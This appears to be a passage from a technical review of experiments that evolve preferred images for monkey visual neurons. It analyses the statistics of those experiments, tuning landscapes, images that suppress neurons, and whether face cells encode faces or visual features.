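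Such examples are easy to find by eye among 154 pairs, even if most pairs have nothing in common. Wang and Ponce therefore tested whether pictures from the same site were more alike than pictures from different sites.

They first tested which parts of the pictures mattered. They ran all the pictures from a search through AlexNet and took the activations from its last convolutional layer, which divides a picture into a 13-by-13 grid. At each grid position, they fitted a linear model to predict the site's firing from the activations there. They then mapped how well each model predicted the firing. This map, called an attribution mask, shows where changes in the picture went with changes in firing.

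The DeePSim and BigGAN masks from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for masks from different sites. The difference was significant (P = 6 × 10⁻⁷), but the ranges largely overlapped, from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites.

A mask marks a location without identifying the feature there. If a site's receptive field covers only the upper left of the picture, both searches will produce masks that are strongest there, even if one picture has a red spot in that area and the other has stripes. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the receptive field, although the experimenters reduced this problem by placing the pictures over each site's field.

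A second analysis tested the features more directly. Wang and Ponce took the most predictive region of each mask and averaged the weights that the linear models in that region gave to AlexNet's features. If both searches had found an orange-red spot, the weights on features that respond to such spots should be high in both. The median correlation between weights was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for randomly chosen sites. This difference was also significant, but tiny. Noise in the fitted weights would lower the correlations, so 0.034 probably understates how much the preferred features had in common.

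Finally, they compared whole pictures using the activations in a late layer of ResNet50. The average similarity was 0.414 for the 154 pairs from the same session and 0.397 for 23,562 pairs from different sessions. The standard deviation among the latter was 0.078, so the size of the difference is

$$d = \frac{0.414 - 0.397}{0.078} \approx 0.2$$

If the similarities follow roughly normal distributions, a random pair from the same session would be more alike than a random pair from different sessions about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

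To bring out the important features, Wang and Ponce also fitted a model to the responses from each search and synthesized a new picture from the model. Similarity rose to 0.539 for the same session and 0.521 for different sessions. The gap hardly changed, so most of the increase came from making all the pictures by the same method. Repeating the comparison in other network layers gave differences of 0.2 to 0.33 standard deviations. In the paired test on artificial units, similarity was also higher for the same unit than for different ones.

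### Why 23,562 pairs are not 23,562 observations

The 23,562 comparison pairs come from matching each of the 154 DeePSim results with the BigGAN results from the other 153 sessions, so every picture is in 153 of the pairs. If one DeePSim picture is a plain brown blob that resembles many BigGAN pictures, it will raise many similarities at once. The *t*-test that gave P = 0.009 treats all these pairs as independent.

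The large number of pairs exaggerates the significance less than one might expect, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 154 same-session pairs. Those pairs aren't fully independent either, since they came from only 87 electrode locations, some of which Wang and Ponce used several times, and one of them nine times. If repeat sessions at an electrode added no new information, the effective sample would be 87, and the *t* statistic would fall from 2.61 to about 2.0, which is borderline evidence. The appropriate value is probably between the two, because repeated sessions were related but not identical.

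The comparison also mixes areas. With 10 sessions in V1, 38 in V4 and 106 in PIT, about 46% of the comparison pairs contain pictures from different areas. Pictures evolved in V1 tend to have more stripes than pictures evolved in IT, so pairs from the same site could be more alike only because both pictures came from the same area. A better comparison would use only other sites in the same area of the same monkey. Shuffling the pairings by electrode would also show how often chance produces a gap as large as 0.017.

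The analysis probably understated the effect. It included all 154 sessions, even those where one or both searches failed and the final picture may have had little to do with the neuron. It also compared whole pictures, which hides small shared features. If two pictures match only in an orange-red spot that covers a twentieth of their area, the rest will keep their overall similarity low.

### One shared feature or several unrelated ones

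One explanation for equal responses to such different pictures is superposition, in which the site responds to several unrelated features, and each generator may have found a different one. Wang and Ponce instead favor the explanation that both pictures contain the same local feature, although they say superposition may still occur at certain times in the response.

Paired pictures are slightly more alike than pictures from different sites, whether the comparison uses the masks, the weights or the whole pictures. This would be unexpected if paired pictures were always unrelated, so the evidence weakly favors shared features on average. It isn't enough to show that most individual sites respond to a single feature.

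The same average could also come from a mixture of sites, some where the pictures share a feature and others where they don't. If pictures with a truly shared feature are one standard deviation more alike than unrelated ones, only about a fifth of the sites would need a shared feature to produce the observed gap. The average would be the same if the pictures at every site shared a small feature that raised their similarity by 0.2 standard deviations.

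Response timing gives some support to the idea of a mixture. In the 87 sessions where both searches succeeded at the looser threshold, the two pictures were less alike when the site's firing followed a different time course for each (r = −0.29). The difference in average firing rate did not predict similarity. Perhaps some sites respond to one feature early and another later, but the time course explained only about 9% of the variation in similarity.

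Multi-unit recordings complicate both explanations. An electrode may pick up one cell that prefers orange spots and another that prefers curved edges. DeePSim images could raise the total firing by exciting the first cell, and BigGAN images by exciting the second. The site would seem to respond to two unrelated features even though each cell responds to only one. Rose and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a picture evolved for a multi-unit site combines simpler features preferred by different cells.

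A more direct test would be to record a well-isolated single neuron's responses to the suspected feature cut out of each picture, and to each picture with the feature removed. If the neuron responds to the shared feature, its firing should stay high for the cutouts and drop for the altered pictures. If it fires just as strongly without the feature, the resemblance between the pictures was probably irrelevant.

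### What a failed search means

BigGAN failed at all ten V1 sites, but DeePSim raised firing at those sites in the same sessions, so the sites were selective. BigGAN's failure must have come from the combination of the site, the generator and the search. V1 neurons respond to small patterns, such as edges at a particular place and angle. BigGAN's code describes objects, so it may be hard to adjust one edge without changing the whole picture.

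If a neuron's response barely changes over the codes that a search tries, the neuron may respond equally to everything. It may also respond very differently to pictures that the search never reached, or noise may be hiding a small improvement.

In PIT, each generator sometimes succeeded where the other failed. Wang and Ponce's counts imply that both searches succeeded in 52 of the 106 sessions, only DeePSim in 15, only BigGAN in 13, and neither in 26. An experimenter using only DeePSim would therefore have recorded 39 failures, including the 13 sessions in which BigGAN increased the firing. An experimenter using only BigGAN would have recorded 41 failures, including the 15 sessions in which DeePSim succeeded.

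BigGAN succeeded in 78% of the PIT sessions where DeePSim succeeded, but in only 33% of those where DeePSim failed. Wang and Ponce suggest that some sites were more responsive or had better signals, which would help both searches. The 26 sessions where both failed may therefore include many poor recordings, so they can't be used to count unselective neurons.

Showing a varied set of fixed images several times each tests selectivity more directly, because it doesn't depend on a search finding images that evoke stronger responses. Rose and colleagues did this with up to several hundred images per session. About 90% of V1/V2 sites responded differently to different images, but only 49% of IT sites did in monkey A and 64% in monkey B. This test can also miss a selective neuron if the set lacks the neuron's preferred pattern or if there are too few repeats to overcome the noise.

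## What the single best image leaves out

Even if a neuron's best image were the same across every run, day and generator, it would be only one point on the neuron's response function $f$. Many different functions have their maximum at the same point.

Imagine images that vary in only two ways. Color $x$ runs from −1 (green) to 1 (red), and curvature $y$ runs from −1 (straight) to 1 (strongly curved). Two neurons respond to them, in spikes per second, as follows:

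$$r_A = 50\,e^{-2[(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2]} \qquad r_B = 25 + 20x + 5y$$

| Image | $(x, y)$ | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, strongly curved | (1, 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Red, slightly curved | (1, 0) | 7 | 45 |
| Red, straight | (1, −1) | 0 | 40 |
| Halfway in both | (0, 0) | 1 | 25 |
| Green, strongly curved | (−1, 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Green, straight | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

A perfect search for the best image would return the same red curve for neurons A and B, with the same firing rate. Neuron A barely fires unless the color and the curve appear together. Neuron B responds mainly to color, fires at half its maximum rate for a middling image, and fires less when the image is made green. Repeating the search would not reveal this difference, because the neurons differ only in how they respond to other images.

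### Predicting responses to other photographs

If an evolved image captures something general about a neuron, photographs that resemble it should also excite the neuron. Ponce and colleagues tested this in three monkeys, running three or four evolutions at one site in each. After each evolution, they compared the top synthetic image with a large collection of photographs, using the AlexNet layer from which DeePSim's codes come. They picked the 10 nearest photographs, 10 from the middle of the range and the 10 farthest away, then showed the monkey all 30 while recording from the same site in the same session.

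Neurons fired most to the evolved images, less to the nearest photographs, and least to the middle and farthest photographs. A line fitted across the three groups fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second per step, depending on the monkey. The evolved image therefore carries some information about responses to pictures not used in the search.

The test is coarse, though, because it compares only three group averages. These can yield a falling line even if the middle and far groups hardly differ, and they don't show how well distance predicts the response to any one photograph. The "near" photographs were also near only relative to the others. For unit Ri-17, the 100 closest had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the evolved image, compared with 0.06 for the middle group and −0.14 for the farthest. A site with a broad preference for animals might pass the test with any animal-like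 picture, including one evolved for a different site. Showing the photographs nearest to another site's evolved image would check for this.

Both toy neurons would also pass. For a near image (1, 0), a middle image (0, 0) and a far image (−1, −1), neuron A's responses are 7, 1 and 0, and neuron B's are 45, 25 and 0. Falling responses show that the best image lies in roughly the right direction, but they don't determine the shape of the function.

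### Changes of position, size and rotation

IT neurons usually keep their preferences when an object moves, changes size or rotates. Ponce and colleagues used three photographs and three evolved images to measure this tolerance in two monkeys. They showed each image at three positions, at widths of one, two and four degrees, and at four rotations from 0 to 80 degrees. They counted a neuron as invariant if the order of its responses to the images, from strongest to weakest, stayed the same after each change.

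The neurons kept their rank order better for the photographs than for the evolved images. The researchers concluded that a neuron's invariance may depend on how effective the test stimulus is, rather than being a fixed property. Near neuron A's peak, for example, a modest change in the image eliminates most of its firing, while far from the peak the same change makes no difference because the neuron is already silent.

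This result could simply reflect the choice of images. The photographs were a near, a middle and a far match to the evolved image, so they probably evoked widely different responses. The evolved images all came from the final generation and probably evoked similar responses. Noise will seldom change the order of three images that evoke 50, 30 and 10 spikes per second, but it will often change the order if they evoke 50, 49 and 48, even in a perfectly invariant neuron. A fairer comparison would match the spread of responses in the two sets, or measure how much the neuron's firing drops when each image is moved or rotated.

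### Slices through a tuning landscape

A classic tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against one property, such as the angle of an edge. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treat each such curve as a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions, where position is the image and height is the firing rate. They mapped responses around evolved images on two-dimensional surfaces in DeePSim's space and found that firing fell off smoothly on all sides in a bell shape. They argued from this that visual neurons signal how far an image is from a prototype.

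For their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce cut one-dimensional slices through BigGAN's space, adding two monkeys to the original pair. They started from the average code $z^*$ of an evolution's last generation and moved along one direction $v$ at a time:

$$r(\alpha) = f\big(G(z^* + \alpha v)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The directions were eigenvectors of the Hessian, ten from the category half of BigGAN's code and ten from the other half. The researchers chose $\alpha$ so that the pictures were set distances apart on the LPIPS scale. Each slice had nine pictures, from −0.40 through 0 to 0.40, and the monkey saw each one five to seven times.

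The 55 experiments covered 1,088 directions, and firing changed significantly along 445 of them. The two groups below add up to slightly more than the stated total.

| | Evolution raised firing strongly | Evolution raised firing weakly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Directions tested | 660 | 436 |
| Directions with a significant change in firing | 342 (52%) | 103 (24%) |
| Bell-shaped, among those | 52% | 25% |
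| Ramp-shaped, among those | 12% | 36% |
| Neither, among those | 36% | 39% |
| Average distance of the peak from the center | 0.178 | 0.253 |

If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of the nine pictures, its average distance from the center would be about 0.25. Weak evolutions produced that average, so their end points were no closer to a peak than expected by chance. After strong evolutions, the peaks were clearly nearer the center, though often not exactly on it.

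The shape of a tuning curve can depend on where the slice is taken. Along $y = 1$, neuron A fires at 1, 7 and 30 spikes per second when $x$ is −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An experimenter who tested only those colors would report a ramp, although the neuron's response peaks at a slightly larger $x$.

### Peaks and axes

A prominent account of face cells says that they have ramps and no peaks. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described each face as a point in a space with many dimensions and found that a cell's firing was proportional to the face's position along a single axis. The formula given in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* is

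$$r = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f} + c_0$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ describes the face by its shape (where the eyes, nose, mouth and outline are) and its appearance (the surface texture once shape is removed). The weights $\mathbf{c}$ define the cell's preferred axis, and $c_0$ is a constant. Neuron B follows this rule, with weights of 20 and 5 and a constant of 25.

Any change to the face that leaves $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{f}$ the same should leave the firing the same. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size and so would not respond to a change in lip shape. Bownds (2017), in *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity*, reproduces the study's highlights, including this flat tuning at right angles to the axis and the reconstruction of faces from about 200 cells.

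On this account a cell has no best face, because a more extreme face along the axis always evokes more firing. The "best image" from a search is only the most extreme one the generator can draw. Ponce and colleagues suggested that their own evolved images might look unrealistic because they lay on tuning axes that extend past anything the animal would normally see.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a small enough piece of any smooth landscape looks flat and tilted. For a small change $\delta$ from a starting image $x_0$,

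$$f(x_0 + \delta) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla f(x_0)$ is the gradient. Away from a peak, this is the axis rule, with a ramp along the gradient and no change at right angles to it. Wang and Ponce offer this kind of explanation for the ramps in earlier work on face cells: the test images may have sampled only one side of a peak.

Their bell-shaped curves have an equally simple alternative explanation. At the top of any smooth landscape, firing can only stay level or fall, whichever way the experimenter moves. If the set of reachable images is curved or bounded, a neuron that follows the axis rule will also have a top within that set. Suppose a generator can draw only images with $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so that $x = \cos\theta$ and $y = \sin\theta$. Neuron B then responds with

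$$r_B = 25 + 20\cos\theta + 5\sin\theta \approx 25 + 20.6\cos(\theta - 14^\circ)$$

Its firing peaks at 14 degrees and falls on both sides, although in terms of color and curvature it has no peak at all.

So Chang and Tsao's rule still describes how face cells respond across the faces tested, accurately enough to predict firing and decode faces. It doesn't establish that firing would keep rising for faces far outside that set. Wang and Ponce have good evidence that ramps become rarer near an optimized image and that one neuron can yield either shape. But they didn't vary images along Chang and Tsao's face dimensions, so they haven't shown that face cells have a peak in that space. An experimenter could test this by following a cell's preferred axis beyond the range of ordinary faces. In the example of neurons A and B, extending color to $x = 2$ would lower A's firing from 50 to 7 spikes per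 second and raise B's to 70.

More recent work from Tsao's laboratory has narrowed the axis account in a different way. Shi and colleagues showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, then fitted one axis to each face cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects. If a cell had a single axis, the two fits should agree. Across 151 cells in one face-selective region, the two fits' weights on the main dimension of the feature space correlated at only 0.16, and neither axis could explain responses to the other kind of image. Artificial units built with a single axis passed the same test, so the method did not cause the mismatch.

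The face axis also changed with time. It matched the object axis for roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, and then, in 62% of the cells in that region, it reversed direction in the two main dimensions. In these cells, a face that evokes strong early firing may evoke weak firing a few dozen milliseconds later. If an evolution experiment uses the total spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds, it combines the two periods, and the best face it produces is a compromise between them. A straight axis can still describe a face cell well if the experimenter specifies the kind of image and the time window.

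### Images that suppress a neuron

Searches for the image that most excites a neuron also miss the images that make it fire less than it does at rest. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues used their digital twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. They compared the predictions with each neuron's baseline, its firing rate during the 300 milliseconds of gray screen before the images began.

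They summarized each neuron's responses $r_i$ to $N$ images by their skewness:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}\right)^3$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean response and $s$ is the standard deviation. Skewness is high when a few images evoke strong firing and the rest evoke almost none, as with neuron A. It is near zero when responses spread evenly above and below the mean, as with neuron B. Skewness varies continuously, but for convenience the group called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse. In V1, 315 of 443 neurons were non-sparse, as were 168 of 205 in V4. These neurons tended to have higher baselines, so their firing could fall as well as rise.

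The least activating images had as much in common as the most activating ones. The group measured similarity with DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgments of which pictures look alike. For all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons, the ten least activating images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random images. Karantzas and colleagues add that the most and least activating images often differ in kind and are not simple inverses. For example, a neuron excited by one texture may be suppressed by an unrelated shape.

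To validate the low end of the response range, the group repeated the two checks they had used for the high end. Non-sparse neurons had usually fired below baseline to the held-out photograph with the weakest predicted response. For sparse neurons, the prediction was no better than a random pick because they barely fired to nearly every image. The evaluator models also predicted responses near the bottom of the range for the least activating images, but neither check involved a new recording.

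In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) made new recordings. They used models of V4 neurons to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted response, and showed them to the monkey in a later session. For the typical neuron, the median response to the high-ranked images exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random photographs, while the median response to the low-ranked images exceeded 5.5%. The low-ranked images also evoked less firing than the gray screen that followed them, so they were not merely featureless. Firing can rebound after suppression, which might exaggerate that difference, but in an example neuron, firing also dropped below its rate before the image appeared.

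Recorded responses support the same conclusion without a model. Their median skewness was 0.87 across 219 V4 neurons, and in public datasets it was 1.17 for V1 and 0.69 for IT.

A reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* objected that none of this was new in principle. Tamura and colleagues had described suppression tuned to complex objects in 2004, and the reviewer doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was much of a conceptual advance. In response, the researchers added the citation and agreed that earlier work had shown suppression to be selective. They argued that their contribution was a broader rule that neurons in each visual area draw both the features that excite them and the features that suppress them from a common set.

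The reviewer was right about the basic phenomenon, as the reply acknowledges. The evidence for the broader rule is that one neuron's most and least activating images also tended to produce extreme predicted responses in other neurons, even in another monkey. But all the V4 twins read their features from the same fixed ResNet50, so some of the overlap between neurons could come from that shared network. Recording many neurons' actual responses to one another's extreme images would settle the question.

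### How much both ends explain

Karantzas and colleagues also found that a linear model based on a V4 neuron's most and least activating images left most of the variation in its predicted firing unexplained. They measured how similar each of 200,000 images was to these two extremes and fitted the model to the twin's predictions. For non-sparse neurons, the two similarities explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only one extreme also worsened the fit. For sparse neurons, the two similarities explained 13%, and only the most activating image mattered.

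Gondur and colleagues trained new networks to imitate their V4 models from a limited number of images. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a mix of images from the top and bottom of the response range worked better than a random sample, while images from only one end worked worse. Synthesized images from both ends also did poorly, probably because they were unlike photographs and too similar to one another.

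People showed the same pattern. Volunteers saw two photographs, guessed which would excite a V4 model neuron more, and learned the answer after each trial. Those who had first studied both the most and the least activating images did best. Those who had studied only the most activating images did about as well as those who had seen no examples. The result is striking because researchers usually describe a neuron by its preferred stimulus, though the experiment covered only ten model neurons.

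A neuron's most activating image doesn't reveal its least activating one either. When Gondur's group compared V4 model neurons that preferred similar features, the neurons' least activating images were no more alike than expected by chance, so an experimenter has to measure both. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which generates verbal descriptions of monkey neurons, accordingly starts from each neuron's most and least activating images.

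### What to report with a maximum

The full response distribution shows whether the best image drives a neuron far more than other images do, or only slightly more than almost anything does. The distribution should come from a fixed set of images, chosen before the search and repeated often enough to average out noise, and it should include the response to a blank screen. The size of the set also matters. For one V4 model neuron, Gondur and colleagues had to search a million images before the extreme ones began to resemble those from a pool of 30 million.

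A report should also describe the changes that don't affect the neuron. Wang analyzes these changes using level sets in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022). A level set contains all the images that evoke the same response. For neuron B, it is a straight line, so moving 0.25 toward red and 1 toward straight leaves the neuron's firing unchanged. For neuron A, it is part of a circle around the peak. Measuring slices through the best image is a practical way to start. Twenty directions with nine pictures each, shown five to seven times, require 900 to 1,260 presentations, or about four to five minutes of display time at the rate Wang and Ponce used for their evolutions.

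Even after strong evolutions, firing did not change significantly along 318 of the 660 directions. Some of these flat slices may be true invariances, but, as with a failed search, noise or too narrow a range of images could also explain the result. A report that claims invariance should therefore also state the range of images and the number of repeats.

For the lower tail, experimenters should show the least activating images again and compare the responses with the response to the blank screen. Natural photographs may work better here than synthesized images, because they suppressed V4 neurons more strongly in Gondur's recordings. If a neuron hardly fires at rest, its spike count can't drop much, however strongly an image suppresses it. Suppression is easier to detect when the neuron is already firing. In V1, a striped pattern at a neuron's preferred orientation evokes strong firing, and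 adding stripes at right angles markedly reduces it. Experimenters could test for the same effect in V4 or IT, even in neurons that are silent at rest, by adding a suspected suppressive feature to the neuron's best image.

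## From an effective image to a claim about what the neuron represents

Researchers who have measured a neuron's responses usually want to sum them up in words, and "face cell" is the best-known label of this kind. It can mean several things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about the cell | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| It fires more to faces than to other objects, on average | Similar average responses to faces and to a varied set of objects |
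| It fires strongly only when the image contains a face | Strong firing to an image without a face |
| It needs the parts of a face in their usual arrangement | Strong firing to single parts, or to parts in the wrong places |
| Its activity affects what the animal sees | No change in perception when an experimenter alters the activity |

A search for preferred stimuli mainly tests the second claim, because it can turn up an effective image that contains no face.

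### The face selectivity index

Experimenters usually decide whether to call a neuron a face cell by calculating a face selectivity index:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{r_f - r_{nf}}{r_f + r_{nf}}$$

Here $r_f$ is the neuron's average response to faces and $r_{nf}$ its average response to other objects. An index of 0 means the averages are equal. At 0.33 the neuron responds twice as strongly to faces, and at 0.5 three times as strongly.

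Face patches are clusters in IT where cells prefer faces, and most of their cells pass any of the usual cutoffs. In *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (2018), 90% of the cells in one patch had an index above 0.33. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2021) reports median indices of 0.60 in a middle patch and 0.92 in a more anterior one, among cells that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits.

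A high index doesn't show that a cell encodes the category, because the index depends on which objects the experimenter chose. A cell might fire at 30 spikes per second to anything round and at 5 to anything else. If the experimenter shows it 20 round faces and 20 objects, two of which are round, it averages 30 for faces and 7.5 for objects, and the index is 0.6. If the objects are all round, such as clocks, plates and apples, the index is 0.

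The index can also exceed 1, because experimenters usually subtract background firing first. One neuron recorded by Bardon and colleagues had an index of 1.18. It fired about 26 spikes per second above background to human faces, and about 4 below background to other objects. When the two averages nearly cancel, the index becomes very large. Responses of 10 and −8 give an index of 9, even though the cell responds only weakly to faces.

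### Pictures that excite face cells but don't look like faces

Bardon and colleagues asked whether face cells respond to faces as a semantic category or to visual features that faces usually contain. Earlier experiments had found that face cells respond moderately to clocks and round fruit, but a defender of the semantic view could dismiss those responses because real faces evoked stronger ones. An image without a face that excited the cells as strongly as a face would be harder to dismiss.

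The group used 39 images evolved from neurons with an index above 0.5 in a middle face patch, and 47 evolved from neurons with an index below zero, nearly all in the same part of IT. They left out face-selective neurons from posterior IT, which often have a high index but are known to respond to a single eye.

The evolved images excited the face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. The neuron with an index of 1.18 responded to its evolved images with 64 spikes per second above background, more than twice its response to human faces.

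People recruited online then judged the images in six experiments, with at least 25 responses per image and no definition of "face". In the first, they typed one word for each image. For the images from face neurons, "monkey" made up 14% of the answers and "face" 4%, compared with 3% and 2% for the images from nonface neurons. The low share for "face" means little by itself, because people tended to call even photographs of faces "woman" or "man". The group therefore measured how close the answers were in meaning to those for face photographs. Answers for the images from face neurons were no closer than answers for photographs of ordinary objects on one measure, and slightly closer on another.

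In the second experiment, people chose one of five labels. When "face" was an option, they chose it for 44% of presentations of the face-neuron images, 27% of the nonface-neuron images and 97% of the face photographs. In the third, they picked which of two photographs looked more like an evolved image. When one photograph was a face, they picked it 68% of the time for face-neuron images and 56% for nonface-neuron images, but they picked dogs slightly more often than faces for both sets of images.

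In the last three experiments, people were asked to click on the mouth, say whether the image contained a face, and rate its "faceness" from 1 to 5. The score for the clicks is their entropy, which is zero if everyone clicks in the same place and rises as the clicks spread out.

| Images | Scatter of clicks on the "mouth" | Share answering that a face was present | Faceness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
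| Photographs of faces | 0.9 | 0.94 | 4.9 |
| Stylized faces | 1.4 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| Evolved from face neurons | 2.2 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Evolved from nonface neurons | 2.5 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 2.6 | 0.05 | 1.2 |

### How far the inference goes

Bardon and colleagues argue that if a face neuron represents the semantic category "face", then any image that excites it as strongly as a face should look like a face. The evolved images excited the neurons that strongly, but people seldom saw a face in them. The group concluded that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but can occur without a face.

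The stylized faces, which the same generator drew from photographs, address the objection that the generator can't draw a recognizable face. The share of "yes" answers fell by 0.75 from photographs to the face-neuron images, but by only 0.10 from photographs to stylized faces. The ratings are weaker evidence because stylization alone accounts for more than half of their drop.

The features are related to faces. People saw a face in the face-neuron images more often than in the nonface-neuron images, by about half a standard deviation. When people rated 131 natural images for face-likeness, the firing of face neurons correlated with the ratings at 0.44 on average, compared with −0.07 for nonface neurons. Face-likeness therefore predicts face neurons' firing moderately well for natural images but poorly for evolved ones.

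This is strong evidence against the claim that face cells fire strongly only to faces. But that is a very high standard, because any detector that works from visual features can probably be fooled by an image optimized for it, even if it hardly ever makes a mistake in ordinary life. Bardon and colleagues accept that the cells may well serve to detect faces, and point out that testing this would require altering the cells' activity.

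A more practical worry is that humans judged images made for monkey neurons. A monkey might see a monkey's face where a person sees a brown smudge, and "monkey" was the most common description of the face-neuron images. The ratings partly address this worry. People gave photographs of monkey faces at least 3 out of 5, so they were willing to count them as faces, but they gave the evolved images only 1.6. Monkeys may still see something in these images that people miss.

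The experiment also tested sites one at a time. A population of cells could represent the category even if each cell responds only to a feature. If one cell fires to dark spots, another to a round outline and a third to a horizontal bar low in the image, an evolved image might excite one of them without exciting all three. The responses of the whole population could still show that the image isn't a face.

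Shi and colleagues have since developed a measure that could test this without human judges. Their score uses the population's response to a single image to detect the switch in tuning that face cells make about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. The switch was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for objects that merely look like faces. It didn't depend only on how strongly the cells fired. Headless bodies excited the cells more than some faces did but didn't trigger the switch, and some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses. If evolved images excited a face patch without triggering the switch, this would support Bardon's conclusion at the population level.

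### Faces that should be there but aren't

Most of these experiments show one object at a time, so they can't reveal any effect of its surroundings. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from face patches in two monkeys while showing scenes 16 degrees wide. They moved each scene so that different parts fell on the cells' receptive fields, which were one to three degrees across.

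In the middle face patch, the cells fired to visible faces, as expected, but also to places where an object hid a face and to heads covered by masks, baskets or paper bags. These responses were slower. Firing to hidden faces exceeded firing to the rest of the scene starting at 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 when the same faces were visible.

The group then edited photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells fired more to the object above the body. A body made no difference when a real face was present, probably because the response was already near its maximum.

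Arcaro and colleagues rotated headless bodies and moved them around to test whether the cells were simply excited by bodies just below their receptive fields. The cells fired most when the missing head would have fallen on the receptive field, largely regardless of the body's orientation. But they also fired when the feet fell there, especially if the body was upside down, so they may be responding to a cruder cue, such as the end of a body.

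These results are consistent with both views. On the semantic view, the cells signal that a face is likely to be present, while on the feature view, a nearby body is one more visual cue that usually accompanies faces. Either way, a description of these cells has to include things outside the receptive field. The 2019 evolution experiments used pictures three degrees wide, so they were unlikely to reveal that a body matters.

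### What responses to other objects reveal

In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how cells in and around face patches responded to hundreds of objects. The cells' responses to nonface objects were graded and predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces, which would be unexpected if face cells used features found only in faces. Features from networks trained to recognize objects in general could account for this relationship, but color and simple shape properties could not.

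Vinken and colleagues criticize studying only a neuron's most effective stimulus. They conclude that a direction in a space of features shared by all objects describes these cells better than a category does.

Researchers can use illusory faces, such as a pattern on toast that looks like a face, to test whether the arrangement of the parts matters. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from 371 sites in eight monkeys. They paired each picture of an illusory face with a picture of the same kind of object that didn't look like a face. Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces, and this difference tended to be larger at sites that preferred real faces more strongly.

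The group cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which made it much harder for people to see a face. The sites still preferred the shuffled illusory faces to the shuffled controls, so their preference for the intact illusory faces isn't enough to show that they respond to face-like arrangements. When the group showed the quarters one at a time, the preference came mainly from those containing the "eyes", which on their own were just parts of objects.

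In Sharma's data, human faceness ratings explained about 0% of the variation in face-selective sites' responses to illusory faces in central IT, and about 2% in anterior IT. In Bardon's data, the correlation was 0.44, or about 19% of the variance. Much of this difference probably comes from the images. Bardon's ranged from ordinary objects to real faces, while Sharma's were all illusory faces, and a correlation usually shrinks when the images cover a narrower range.

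Sharma and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all the sites together, which partly addresses the objection that a population may carry information that single cells lack. The predictions explained only 2.5% of the variance in central IT and 6.7% in anterior IT. But they tested only illusory faces and a linear readout, and a more complex one might do better.

These recordings all come from monkeys. Studies of the human brain have generally found similar responses to faces and to face-like objects, but Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, note that it remains unclear how far the two share a neural basis.

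### The case for a code specific to faces

Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and their colleagues have gathered much of the evidence that face patches are specialized for faces. The cells cluster together, which is itself a reason to suspect specialization. They are also sensitive to fine differences in facial geometry, and stimulating face patches distorts a monkey's perception of faces but not of other objects.

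Some of the evidence concerns how facial features are arranged. Sharma and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that face cells respond less when a face is upside down, when it is scrambled into many small pieces, or when the eyes are inverted within an upright face. In one experiment, tuning to a single facial feature was twice as strong when the other features were in their usual places around it. The position of the mouth shouldn't affect a cell that responds only to an eye.

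More recent evidence suggests the opposite for the patches thought to encode identity. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of different macaques. The neurons responded mostly to particular local features and showed very little selectivity for combinations of them.

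The switch Shi and colleagues discovered may explain why experiments with different stimuli led to different conclusions. Before the switch, cells encode faces and other objects in the same way, which agrees with Vinken's results. After it, they respond to additional differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes. Given enough cells, the later responses identified individual faces better than the earlier ones. The change didn't occur for objects, so an experiment using only objects would have missed it.

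Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the work, similarly suggested in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories described the same cells at different times. Johannes Fahrenfort, also an outside researcher, doubted that the switch necessarily marks a move from detecting a face to identifying it. He thought it might instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

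The switch is convincing evidence that part of the response is specific to faces. It doesn't show that only a face can make the cells fire strongly, because other images can evoke the general early response. It also doesn't show that the later code depends on the arrangement of a whole face, since a cell could develop new tuning to several separate features.

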